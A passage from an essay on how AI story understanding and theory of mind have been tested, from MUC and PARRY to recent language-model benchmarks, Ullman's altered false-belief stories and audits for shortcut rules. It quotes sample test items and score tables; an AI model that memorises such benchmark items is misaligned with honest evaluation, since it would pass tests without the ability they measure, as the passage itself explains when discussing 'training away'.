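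AutoSlog used a sentence in which the Salvadoran president implicated four officers to generate a candidate rule that the object of the verb "implicate" is the perpetrator of a terrorist act. A reader who tracks beliefs would conclude only that the president thinks the officers were the perpetrators, or wants others to think so. But in news about terrorism the rule might well find the name in the answer key, and could keep doing so in any number of new articles of the same kind. A blind test exposes rules that work only on the programmers' own examples, but not shortcuts that also work on the test texts.

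### Whether the tests rewarded the wrong work

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made a more general complaint in 1994, in a passage that Mueller quotes. He argued that any test easy enough for the programs of the day had to be too limited to be scientifically interesting. He observed that MUC entrants were using less and less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates, because these brought the quickest gains on a narrow task. He compared this to trying to fly by "building bigger springs" instead of discovering the airfoil. A contest that measures height will reward bigger springs because they do get a jumper higher.

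The same episode is the best evidence for both Shieber's complaint and Lehnert's case for blind tests. Researchers at one laboratory were so dissatisfied with their results in 1991 that they set aside most of their program, including a full grammatical parser and a component for inferring the best explanation of a text. They had noticed that the Massachusetts group's program did much less processing and scored well. Their replacement, FASTUS, took a month to build and matched the Massachusetts program in 1992. Shieber would see this as a group giving up on explanation because filling slots in a form did not require it. Lehnert saw experienced researchers change their minds because of a result, which she had almost never seen in academic life. She had watched people defend the same approach for 15 or 20 years, unmoved by any argument at an ordinary conference.

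Both are right about FASTUS. The laboratory learned that its elaborate component did not help with the task, which demonstrations on its own examples would probably not have shown. The test had no question about why the guerrillas attacked, so the laboratory did not learn whether the component would have helped with one. Shieber's objection is therefore stronger against the choice of task than against testing on unseen text. Organisers could have kept the unseen texts and added a slot for what each party believed, although in 1992 most programs would probably have left it blank.

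Work on belief and motive declined in these years. Charniak moved to statistical methods for parsing, and Lehnert to information extraction. Mueller agrees that measurement can skew research, but he does not blame the decline entirely on the conferences. He guesses that some people ran out of ideas, some preferred success on an easy problem to failure on a hard one, and others followed the funding.

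Patrick Winston's Genesis group at MIT later went back to the older approach. Its program read short plot summaries in simple English, the best known being one of *Macbeth*. The program applied common-sense rules that the group had written, such as that killing someone may anger that person's family, and then searched the chains of cause and effect for patterns such as revenge. It could report that *Macbeth* contained revenge even though the summary did not use the word. By changing a few rules, the group could also make the program interpret the same events as readers with different loyalties or cultures would. The group tried to reproduce behaviours that it found interesting in human readers, rather than to score well on a large body of text.

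This was a reasonable way to study revenge, which no MUC template mentioned. But it had the same weakness as the Yale sessions, because the people who wrote the rules also prepared the summaries, in English that the program could parse. A group that chooses which behaviour to study can still have someone else write the stories.

### McCarthy's questions today

McCarthy's questions about the robbed furniture salesman combine the two, since he took the story from a newspaper and asked about much more than a template would hold. The salesman, John J. Hug, had given the robbers $1,200, and they wanted more. Two of them pushed him down an elevator shaft, and a third tried to crush him with the car. Hug flattened himself at the bottom, and the car stopped about a foot above him.

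Mueller illustrates what information extraction could get from this. His template gives the place, the type of incident, Hug's name and description, and "two robbers" as the perpetrators. Even at this level it loses a man, because the article mentions the third robber separately. McCarthy wanted a program to answer such questions as these:

- Did Hug want to be crushed?
- What would have happened if he had not flattened himself?
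- Did the robbers tell him their names?
- Did he know he was going to be robbed?
- Does he know that he was robbed?

Mueller explains why even the simple ones are hard to program. To explain why Hug flattened himself, a program has to infer that the descending car could crush him, that Hug realised this, and that he therefore wanted to avoid it. The second inference is about a belief, and it is easy to leave out because the first seems to lead directly to the third.

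No program could answer such questions when Mueller wrote, but current language models answer them easily, as readers can check by pasting the article into a chatbot. A model will typically answer that Hug had no warning of the robbery but certainly knew about it afterwards, because the robbers had made him hand over the money. This is a great advance by any standard that Lehnert, Mueller or McCarthy applied to the programs of their day, and it would be unreasonable to treat current models as another SAM.

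The answers about Hug are weak evidence about belief, though. McCarthy's list has been in print since 1990 and Mueller's paper is on the web, so the story and the questions may have been in a model's training data. Even if they were not, "no" and "yes" are the usual answers for the victim of any robbery. A small change to the story makes those answers less reliable. Suppose the men push Hug down the shaft as soon as they arrive, empty the cash register while he is lying there, and leave. Just after the car stops above him, he knows that somebody has tried to kill him, but he has no way of knowing that he has been robbed. A model that answers correctly for both versions has at least used more than the word "robbers".

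### How far the comparison with the early programs holds

The collapse of early programs that had looked clever gives little reason to expect language models to fail in the same way. Most of the collapses in this section came from a lack of *coverage*, meaning the range of words, situations and facts that a program can handle. FRUMP misread the Amin story because it lacked one word and the Jerusalem story because it lacked one script. The Massachusetts program had no information about birds. DeJong thought the remedy was thousands more entries, and training on an enormous body of text has given language models something like that.

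The old programs also had faults that more coverage would not have fixed. Even with a much larger dictionary, FRUMP would still have turned a willingness to resume relations into an established fact, because it had no way to record the difference. Adding entries for marbles and baskets to BORIS would not have let it represent Sally's false belief. These were faults of method, and anyone who had the design could find them by reading it.

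A language model's broad coverage makes faults in its method harder to find. When FRUMP lacked a script, it often produced nothing, and on 5 April it ignored 13 stories that it should have been able to read. Its mistakes were often absurd, so a reader could tell that something was missing. A language model has been trained on so many stories that a guess based on what usually happens to robbery victims, or to people who leave a room, will very often be right, and the model will explain the guess fluently even when it is wrong. Correct answers on a wide range of subjects therefore show that the model has the coverage the early programs lacked, but they do not show whether it reaches those answers by working out what each character knows.

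It is also harder now to find text that a program has not seen. DeJong could be sure that FRUMP had no rules written for the news of 5 April 1979, because he wrote its rules before that news happened. The MUC organisers only had to hold back 100 articles from fifteen teams. Someone testing a language model has to rule out most of what has been published online. DeJong's solution of using text written after the program was finished is still one of the most reliable.

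## Comparisons with human performance

The tests on news stories scored a program against an answer key. Researchers can also compare a program with people. The most thorough early comparison involved PARRY, a program that read no stories but simulated a paranoid patient in an interview with a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford first described it in 1971. PARRY stored explicit values for its emotions and, in one version, a set of delusions. Colby's group tested it with far more people than anyone used to test SAM or BORIS.

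### PARRY and the psychiatrists

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) outlines how PARRY worked. The psychiatrist typed one sentence at a time, on any subject. PARRY searched it for words and phrases and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult, such as "You are mentally ill", raised a number for anger. A threat, such as a question about whether the Mafia knew the patient was there, raised a number for fear. A third number, for mistrust, depended on the other two. Friendly and neutral sentences lowered all three. PARRY then used the topic and the three numbers to pick a ready-made reply from a list.

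PARRY attributed intentions to the psychiatrist, which is part of theory of mind, but it did so by matching phrases. Colby and Hilf wrote that a better version would need a rich memory of beliefs from which it could draw inferences.

In the tests described in Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974), eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, a real one and PARRY, without knowing that a computer might be playing a patient. There were only three real patients, one of whom took part six times. A member of Colby's group corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached PARRY, because the slightest error could disrupt the program. The psychiatrists rated how paranoid each patient seemed from 0 to 9, and another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts.

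Of these 41 psychiatrists, 15 gave PARRY the higher final rating, 20 gave it to the real patient and six rated them equal. Colby took the nearly even split as support for the simulation. But he had pooled two versions of PARRY, a strong one with delusions about the Mafia and a weak one that was merely suspicious. The psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak one as less paranoid, so the split was nearly even partly because these differences offset each other. The difference between the versions is better evidence, because it shows that changing PARRY's settings changed how paranoid it seemed in the expected direction.

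Colby's group then sent transcripts to new judges, told them that one of the two patients was a computer, and asked which one it was. The group later repeated the test with RANDOM-PARRY, a program that replied with PARRY's sentences picked at random, regardless of what the psychiatrist had typed.

| Judges | Program | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) |
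| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY | 69 | 34 (49%) |

Guessing would get half of these right. The samples are small, and the first result is compatible with a true rate from 36 to 66 per cent. Even so, RANDOM-PARRY did not model fear or anger and could not interpret questions, and the psychiatrists did no better at spotting it. Colby sensibly concluded that a test is weak if a random program can pass it.

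The result also shows why failing to tell a program from a person is poor evidence that the two work alike. PARRY and RANDOM-PARRY both passed, but they chose their replies in quite different ways, so they can't both have worked like a patient.

One psychiatrist's comments while interviewing the strong version of PARRY suggest how a random program could pass as a patient. When PARRY answered a question with "No one has any power over gangsters", the psychiatrist called this a non sequitur, but added that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. When another reply made no sense, the psychiatrist said the question hadn't worked very well. Psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be evasive, so a reply that ignores the question can pass for a symptom. It would have been much harder for a program to pass as a cheerful, cooperative person.

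Colby and Hilf (1973) learned more in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* by having psychiatrists rate the replies on twelve scales. PARRY scored higher than the patients on six of them, including anger (2.96 against 2.03), suspiciousness and failure to understand language. The patients scored higher for delusions (3.06 against 1.51). So psychiatrists could detect differences in the transcripts, although they had not been able to use them to pick out the machine.

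Colby and Hilf also compared PARRY's ratings with RANDOM-PARRY's and concluded that PARRY performed significantly better. It did on two scales, thought disorder and bizarreness, but the difference on failure to understand language was not significant. That result counts against PARRY, because its emotions depended entirely on how it classified what the psychiatrist typed. Only 25 psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY on this scale, so a larger sample might have shown an advantage.

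Colby and Hilf had conceded in their earlier report that PARRY would fail a stricter test, in which people expert in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

### Readers as a guide to building BORIS

The BORIS group had used readers to guide the program's design rather than to test it. According to Dyer, some readers answered questions soon after reading a story and, two weeks later, recalled it in as much detail as they could. Others did the two tasks in the opposite order. Psychologists call records of these responses *protocols*.

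The story DIVORCE-1 never states that Richard agrees to be Paul's lawyer. Many readers inferred it as soon as Richard eagerly picked up the phone, and BORIS made the same inference. This agreement is weak evidence that BORIS understood the story as people do, because its designers could have written a rule to match whatever the readers inferred. To test whether BORIS understood stories as people do, they would have needed readers and stories that had played no part in its design.

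BORIS's developers got something close to a comparison with human performance by accident, when they found that questions changed the program's memory of DIVORCE-1. After BORIS had read that Richard offered to drive Paul home for a change of clothes, Dyer asked it why Paul went home and why he changed. BORIS added both events to its memory, although the story hadn't stated either. The developers first thought this was a bug and tried to remove it. Later experiments at Yale found that questions could alter people's memories of stories in a similar way.

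This is better evidence than the inference about Richard because nobody had designed BORIS to make the mistake. Shared mistakes also tend to be more informative than shared right answers, since almost any competent method reaches the right answer. But the same mistake can have different causes. In BORIS, the same procedure checked a question's assumptions and added new information to memory, and the experiments did not show that people have such a procedure.

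The Yale psychologists also tested one of the theories behind BORIS on people. The program stored patterns of bad planning that often match a proverb, such as counting your chickens before they hatch. In an experiment by Colleen Seifert, eight people each read three stories built on different patterns and wrote a new story similar to each one. Another 20 people then sorted the 24 new stories by plot. The stories fell into three clear groups, one for each pattern, even where stories from different groups shared a subject such as job hunting. This is good evidence that people notice such patterns. BORIS did not sort the stories, so the experiment does not show how well the program recognised the patterns.

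Dyer designed BORIS to link emotions to goals and events, but not directly to places. If it read only that John was really upset while at the restaurant, it could not answer how John felt at the restaurant. Dyer predicted from this that people, too, would tend to forget John's mood if the story gave no reason for it. They might after two weeks, but anyone who had just read the sentence could answer the question, so on this one-line story BORIS would have done much worse than the people it was modelled on.

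### Three studies from 2024

The strongest case for theory of mind in language models is also based on comparing them with people. Three studies from 2024 made that case particularly well. The models they tested are long out of date, but people still argue about the studies' designs.

Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) used 40 new false-belief tasks, written by research assistants who did not know his hypothesis. Half followed the plot of the Sally-Anne story, and half used a container with a misleading label. In one task, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. The model must complete one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam thinks is in it.

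Each task also had three control versions in which Sam is not mistaken, because the label is correct, she has looked inside, or a friend has told her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions. A model had to complete 16 sentences, and he counted the task as solved only if all 16 were right. A model that chose between popcorn and chocolate at random would manage this about once in 65,000 attempts. One that always gave the word on the label as Sam's belief would fail whenever she had looked inside a mislabelled bag.

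GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and the older and smaller models solved none. Kosinski judged that GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds had in earlier studies, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. The comparison is rough, and probably unfair to GPT-4, because the children had not taken his test and had not needed 16 right answers in a row. The controls are the best part of the study because they exclude many of the simple rules that would get the Sally-Anne story right. They did not settle whether the models have theory of mind, partly because Tomer Ullman had already made an earlier model fail by changing small details in such stories.

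In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with a total of 1,907 people on the same tests. These covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas (remarks the speaker doesn't realise are tactless) and stories involving lies and misunderstandings. The researchers wrote new items for every test except irony. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas, where it did badly. Llama 2 beat people only on faux pas.

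Both faux pas results were misleading. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible and that she should get some new ones. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. Llama 2 had done well because it nearly always answered that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers rewrote the stories to imply that the speaker did know, Llama 2's answers hardly changed.

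Strachan and colleagues concluded that the models' behaviour was consistent with the results of human reasoning about minds, and that researchers need systematic tests to avoid superficial comparisons. Their follow-up strongly supports the second point, because it showed that a reader relying on the original scores would have credited the wrong model with understanding tactless remarks.

The third study, *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on Higher-Order Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) by Winnie Street and colleagues, tested beliefs about beliefs. Chen and colleagues count it, along with Kosinski's, among the favourable studies in their survey. Street and colleagues wrote seven short stories, each with 20 statements to mark as true or false. Half of the statements were about facts, as a control, and the rest ranged from the second order to the sixth. "Ana thinks that Ben wants Cleo to believe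 it" has three layers, and a sixth-order statement has six, which makes it hard to follow.

More than 29,000 adults each judged one statement. On the statements about mental states, people averaged 90 per cent and GPT-4 scored 89. On those of the sixth order, GPT-4 scored 93 per cent and people averaged 82. Street and colleagues concluded that the best models had developed a generalised capacity for theory of mind.

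The sixth-order result is less reliable than the size of the human sample suggests, because it is based on only 14 statements, two per story. GPT-4 got 13 of them right, or 93 per cent, and two more mistakes would have put it below the human average. The result for all 70 statements about mental states is more reliable, and it shows that GPT-4 was about as good as an average adult at this task.

### Newer models

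Models have improved considerably since then. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted psychologists' tests into 8,513 multiple-choice items of 46 kinds, in Chinese and English. Each of 22 models answered every question five times, with the four options in a different order each time. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80. On the kinds of task that earlier tests of language models had used, average accuracy per item clusters between 90 and 100 per cent, so many of these items no longer separate good models from very good ones.

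Most models scored between 80 and 95 per cent on emotions, desires and non-literal language, but the typical score was about 20 per cent on perception, which includes working out what somebody else can see. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent, so the models must have been favouring some wrong option. Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficulty in taking another person's perspective. Another possible cause is that the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through a spatial layout in writing first.

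CogToM may also overstate GPT-5.1's ability, because GPT-5.1 helped to write it. Experts wrote the first examples of each kind of question, GPT-5.1 generated many more, and human annotators answered them independently. When their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, the team revised or dropped the question. This is a reasonable way to remove faulty questions, but it will also have removed some good ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong.

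Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and included a human score in *CoMMET*. They started from illustrated stories that psychologists use with children, and had a Gemini model write new ones in the same form. In an example of the hardest kind, Leo asks his mother for a red toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants the blue robot, but she doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo thinks she means the robot. The question is why he is surprised when he opens the bag.

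A story counted as correct only if every answer about it was correct. These are some of the scores, in per cent, for stories presented without pictures:

| | All stories | Belief | Belief combined with desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 84 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 92 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 96 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | 98 | 57 |

All three models beat the human score, Claude Opus 4.7 by a wide margin. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are probably a minimum for what models can do.

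The human score should be treated with caution. People got only a quarter of the stories like Leo's right, which is odd because the instructions to Gemini asked for puzzles suitable for second-grade children. Six of the nine human category scores are exact eighths, such as 62.5% and 87.5%, which suggests that each is based on few attempts. The marking may also have lowered people's scores. The expected answer about Leo includes the fact that he didn't realise his mother hadn't heard him. Someone who writes "He thought the robots had sold out" has understood Leo but left out part of the expected answer. Models usually write fuller answers, so thoroughness may explain some of their lead.

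The models' scores in this category are also unstable. When Chen and colleagues added pictures, which the models did not need, Claude's score fell from 57 to 29 per cent while GPT-5.4's rose from 48 to 57. There were probably only 21 stories of this kind, so a few answers can cause changes this large. The example also reveals after the first question that Leo's mother didn't hear him, which makes the later questions easier for a model that got the first one wrong.

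### Whether a test for people works on a model

Even a perfect score would not settle whether the test measures theory of mind in a language model (its construct validity). In children, answering correctly about Sally's false belief is a sign of a more general ability that also helps them keep secrets and play tricks. The same answer from a language model might not be a sign of that ability.

Prior exposure is the most obvious reason. Even the new items in Kosinski's and Strachan's studies had familiar plots. CogToM's results are consistent with this explanation, since models did much better on the kinds of task from earlier tests than on the ones Tong and colleagues introduced. But the new tasks may also be harder, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

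Models and people also differ in memory. A model has the whole story in its input while it answers, so passing the control question about where the marble was at first is much less of an achievement for it than for a child. Similarly, an adult may get a sixth-order statement in Street's test wrong by losing track of who thinks what about whom, which is a failure of memory more than of theory of mind. GPT-4's lead at that level might therefore show only that it handled long sentences well. The factual statements in the test partly check for this, although following a long list of facts isn't quite the same as following a deeply nested thought.

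Models can also have limits that people don't. A person taking CogToM could sketch the scene before choosing an option, but the models could not, so their perception scores may understate what they could do if they had room to reason first.

The most serious difference is that a model may reach the answer in a different way than a person does. Children can generally work out what someone else can see long before they understand irony, so a child who understands an ironic remark can very probably do both. The same inference would be unreliable for the models in CogToM, which scored highly on non-literal language and very poorly on perception. CogToM's perception tasks may be harder than anything a toddler can pass, which weakens the comparison. Still, a profile this different is a good reason not to assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a child.

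The main reply is that people don't have to meet this standard. Psychologists infer a four-year-old's theory of mind from what she says and does, without inspecting her brain, and children may use shortcuts too. In an early version of his paper in 2023, Kosinski argued that if a model can solve false-belief tasks just by exploiting patterns in language, we can't be sure that people don't do the same. If they do, researchers would need to re-examine decades of work on children.

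This is a strong reply to anyone who would accept no behaviour as evidence that a machine has theory of mind. It also applies to sceptics who treat every wrong answer as proof that a model lacks it. People made many mistakes in CoMMET, and GPT-4 seemed to fail the curtains question mostly because it avoided committing to an answer. A critic who excuses such errors in people should at least check whether the same excuse applies to the model.

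Holding people and AI to the same standard does not require giving them the same test. Psychologists devised the false-belief task to rule out simpler explanations of a right answer, so people have had to meet this standard too. But which explanations the task rules out depends on who takes it. A psychology student who took a course on child development last year has quite likely read the answer somewhere, so no researcher would use the Sally-Anne story to find out whether she has a theory of mind. A language model has been trained on far more text about the story than she has read. Researchers would still credit the student with a theory of mind because of how she deals with other people, which story questions do not measure.

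## Altered stories and checks for shortcuts

Researchers can learn more from story questions by checking what a good score depends on. One check is to give a model altered stories. Another, which doesn't involve a model, is to look for simple rules that give the right answers without using any information about anyone's beliefs.

### The transparent bag

An early version of Kosinski's study appeared in February 2023 and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief stories. Later that month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of the stories and got very different results.

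The first was the story about Sam and the mislabelled bag of popcorn. GPT-3.5 had given a probability of 99 per cent to the right answer, that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. One of Ullman's altered versions goes like this:

A clear plastic bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, but its label says "chocolate". The contents are visible through the plastic. Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label.

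Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should not fool her. GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of 95 per cent to "chocolate".

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. Ullman altered each story in four ways, and GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer every time:

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
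| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | Basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

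The question about Mark is the best of these because it adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should expect to find it there. A model that has learned to name the first location in stories like this will answer "basket" for both John and Mark.

Some of the other cat stories are less clear because they still include a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. That sentence is confusing once Mark has phoned him, and a careful reader might decide that John still expects the cat to be in the basket.

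Ullman also corrected one result after noticing an extra space between two sentences of his prompt. He had first reported that, in the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer when asked what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. Without the space, GPT-3.5 favoured the correct answer, popcorn, by 58 per cent to 36. The model therefore gave opposite answers to two questions about the same belief.

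Ullman argues that researchers should not average the eight failures with Kosinski's successes. If a machine gets a hundred multiplications such as 3 × 7 right and then fails on 213 × 261, it may have memorised the small ones, and a score of 99 per cent would hide this. That is a good reason to distrust averages. But many people who understand multiplication would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so a failure on a harder item is evidence against an ability only if the extra difficulty doesn't explain it.

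Natalie Shapira and colleagues soon applied Ullman's alterations to a larger set of Kosinski's stories, as part of a wider stress test of language models. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8 per cent of the transparent-container items right. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50 per cent, so the models must have been choosing the word on the label most of the time. Shapira's group concluded that the models' earlier successes relied on shallow rules of thumb.

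### What a failure means

A wrong answer about the transparent bag has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things about what would help:

| Explanation | What the model does | What should improve its answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking of beliefs | Follows a surface cue, such as the label | Very little, unless the cue changes |
| Fragile tracking | Often works out beliefs, but is easily thrown off | Room to reason, or a second try |
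| Misreading the altered fact | Can work out beliefs, but misses what the new fact implies | Stating what it implies |

Pi and colleagues tested the misreading explanation by adding one missing step at a time. In one of their fourteen stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with "jam" on the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. Each model answered repeatedly, and these are its percentages of right answers:

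| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| It is "see-through" | 19 | 20 |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 19 | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what the label says | – | 27 |
| She also visualises what is inside | – | 56 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so vocabulary was not the problem. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. An almost identical sentence about recognising the label helped very little, so adding just any sentence after the label was not enough.

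This fits the misreading explanation for GPT-4, which could use the fact that Anna knew what was in the container but seldom inferred it from her looking. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing even when told that she knew, so it probably had trouble with more than that inference. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind.

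Their result only partly excuses GPT-4, though. Knowing what plastic is like may be a separate demand from theory of mind, but the Sally-Anne story tests the step from seeing something to knowing about it. TALE-SPIN lacked a similar step in the story where Bill Bird let Henry Ant drown.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites an experiment by Strachan's group in which people also did worse on altered stories, although models did much worse still. The result partly corrects Ullman's 2023 argument, which assumed that people would find his alterations trivial.

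Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about language models to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the answers people give, while others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Favourable studies mostly compare answers, whereas researchers use altered stories to try to test the computation, so a model can do well in one kind of study and badly in the other without contradiction. Hu and colleagues think the computation matters more, because nobody could test every situation in which people use theory of mind.

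They also describe how a test can mislead in either direction. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. A model may also answer wrongly just because a longer, odder story is harder to follow. Even a seemingly harmless addition can mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may wonder why and decide that she must be relying on the label.

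Repeated testing causes a further problem, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". A company can train its model on the stories it failed, and the model will then pass those stories without any change in how it handles new ones. For this reason, Ullman had declined to publish a program for generating altered stories, and he apologised in a footnote for probably having helped the companies anyway.

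### Newer models on the same alterations

To get around this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for seven of Ullman's eight alterations, two for each. They gave them to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering, and to a Claude model with this reasoning switched off. An answer scored 1 if it and its explanation were right. It scored 0.5 if the explanation was only nearly right, or if the model corrected itself when asked why. These are the averages for each pair of stories:

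| Alteration | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a wrong label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Character can't read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Trusted friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character wrote the label | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
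| Object moved from on top of one thing to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character knows about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning models mostly passed the stories about labels, including the one with the transparent container, which GPT-4 had failed. Ullman's results on these stories therefore apply to the models of 2023 but not to later ones. His results on moving a visible object have held up better, since every model in the table did badly on both versions.

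Fragile tracking explains some of the remaining mistakes about labels. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed there were shoes inside. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning generally helps in this way, by making models better at finding solutions that were already within their reach.

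The results for moved objects are harder to explain. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin then moves the flower onto a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude correctly lists who was in the room for each event, then calls the story a classic false-belief task and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. The summary does not mention that Adu might see the flower as he walks in.

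De Haan and colleagues suggest that a model has to picture the scene to notice this. Another possibility is that Claude recognised the plot and gave the answer that usually goes with it. Some scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint from an earlier study support this second explanation. They come from a reworded version of ToMi, a test made of Sally-Anne stories, which asks about characters who are mistaken and characters who are not:

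| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The reasoning model o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but got nearly two thirds of the true-belief questions wrong, even though those don't require picturing a glass chest. More reasoning made o3-mini better on false beliefs and much worse on true ones. Both models seem to have been biased toward answering that characters in such stories are mistaken. With longer reasoning, o1 improved slightly on true beliefs, so the pattern did not hold for every model, but a score on false beliefs alone would have been badly misleading about all of them.

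The zeros for moved objects are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because there were only four such stories and the right answer is debatable. Someone who comes home for a flower he left on the chest may well glance at the chest first. All the models in these two tables date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so the moved-object result may not hold for newer models either.

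### Finding rules that pass the test

Researchers can also examine a test before giving it to any model. This matters most when a program generates the stories from templates, because templates easily create patterns. For example, if characters were mistaken whenever somebody left in the third sentence, a model could learn to answer by checking where in the story somebody left.

In 2019, Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel found that models could solve the generated false-belief tests of the time without theory of mind, by using regularities in the data. They created ToMi as a replacement. As Chen and colleagues describe it, ToMi has a more balanced mix of story types and adds random distracting sentences. It also asks every kind of question about each story: where the object is, where it was at first, and what each character believes, including what they think the other believes.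 A model gets credit for a story only if it answers all the questions correctly.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, developed a general method of searching for such regularities. They had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a generated test that goes up to fourth-order beliefs. The model got over 95 per cent of the third- and fourth-order questions right but only 89.5 per cent of the easier first- and second-order ones, and its written reasoning made little sense. So they checked the test by hand and found a rule that answered nearly every question.

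Their audit works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of questions with their answers, covering every question type.
2. Ask a language model to suggest rules that might predict the answers, such as "name the last container mentioned".
3. Write each rule as a short program that learns nothing.
4. Run it on other questions from the same test. Its score is a *shortcut baseline*, the score that a simple rule reaches using only surface regularities.
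5. Compare this with the score from guessing or from always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. If the rule beats it by at least 20 percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the test fails.
6. Repeat the process three times.

A separate check looks for giveaways in the wording, such as right answers that tend to be longer. For a surface feature *Z* and the correctness *Y* of an answer, it computes

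*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Y*)

where *I* is the mutual information, meaning how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about correctness, and *H* is the uncertainty to begin with. The result is 0 if the feature is no help and 1 if it settles the matter. A test fails if the average over several features is 0.15 or more.

Four of the eight tests failed:

| Test | Rule | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
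| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the first person in the question left | 95% overall, 99% for third and fourth order |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 87% overall |
| FANToM | Answer that a person knows something if their name is in the relevant extract; never pick "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% overall |

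To answer where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the Hi-ToM rule uses only the location of the beans when Nathan left. It uses no information about Emma or Jack. The rule does depend on what Nathan could have seen, so it accounts for a first-order belief, but a test that claims to measure fourth-order belief should require more than that.

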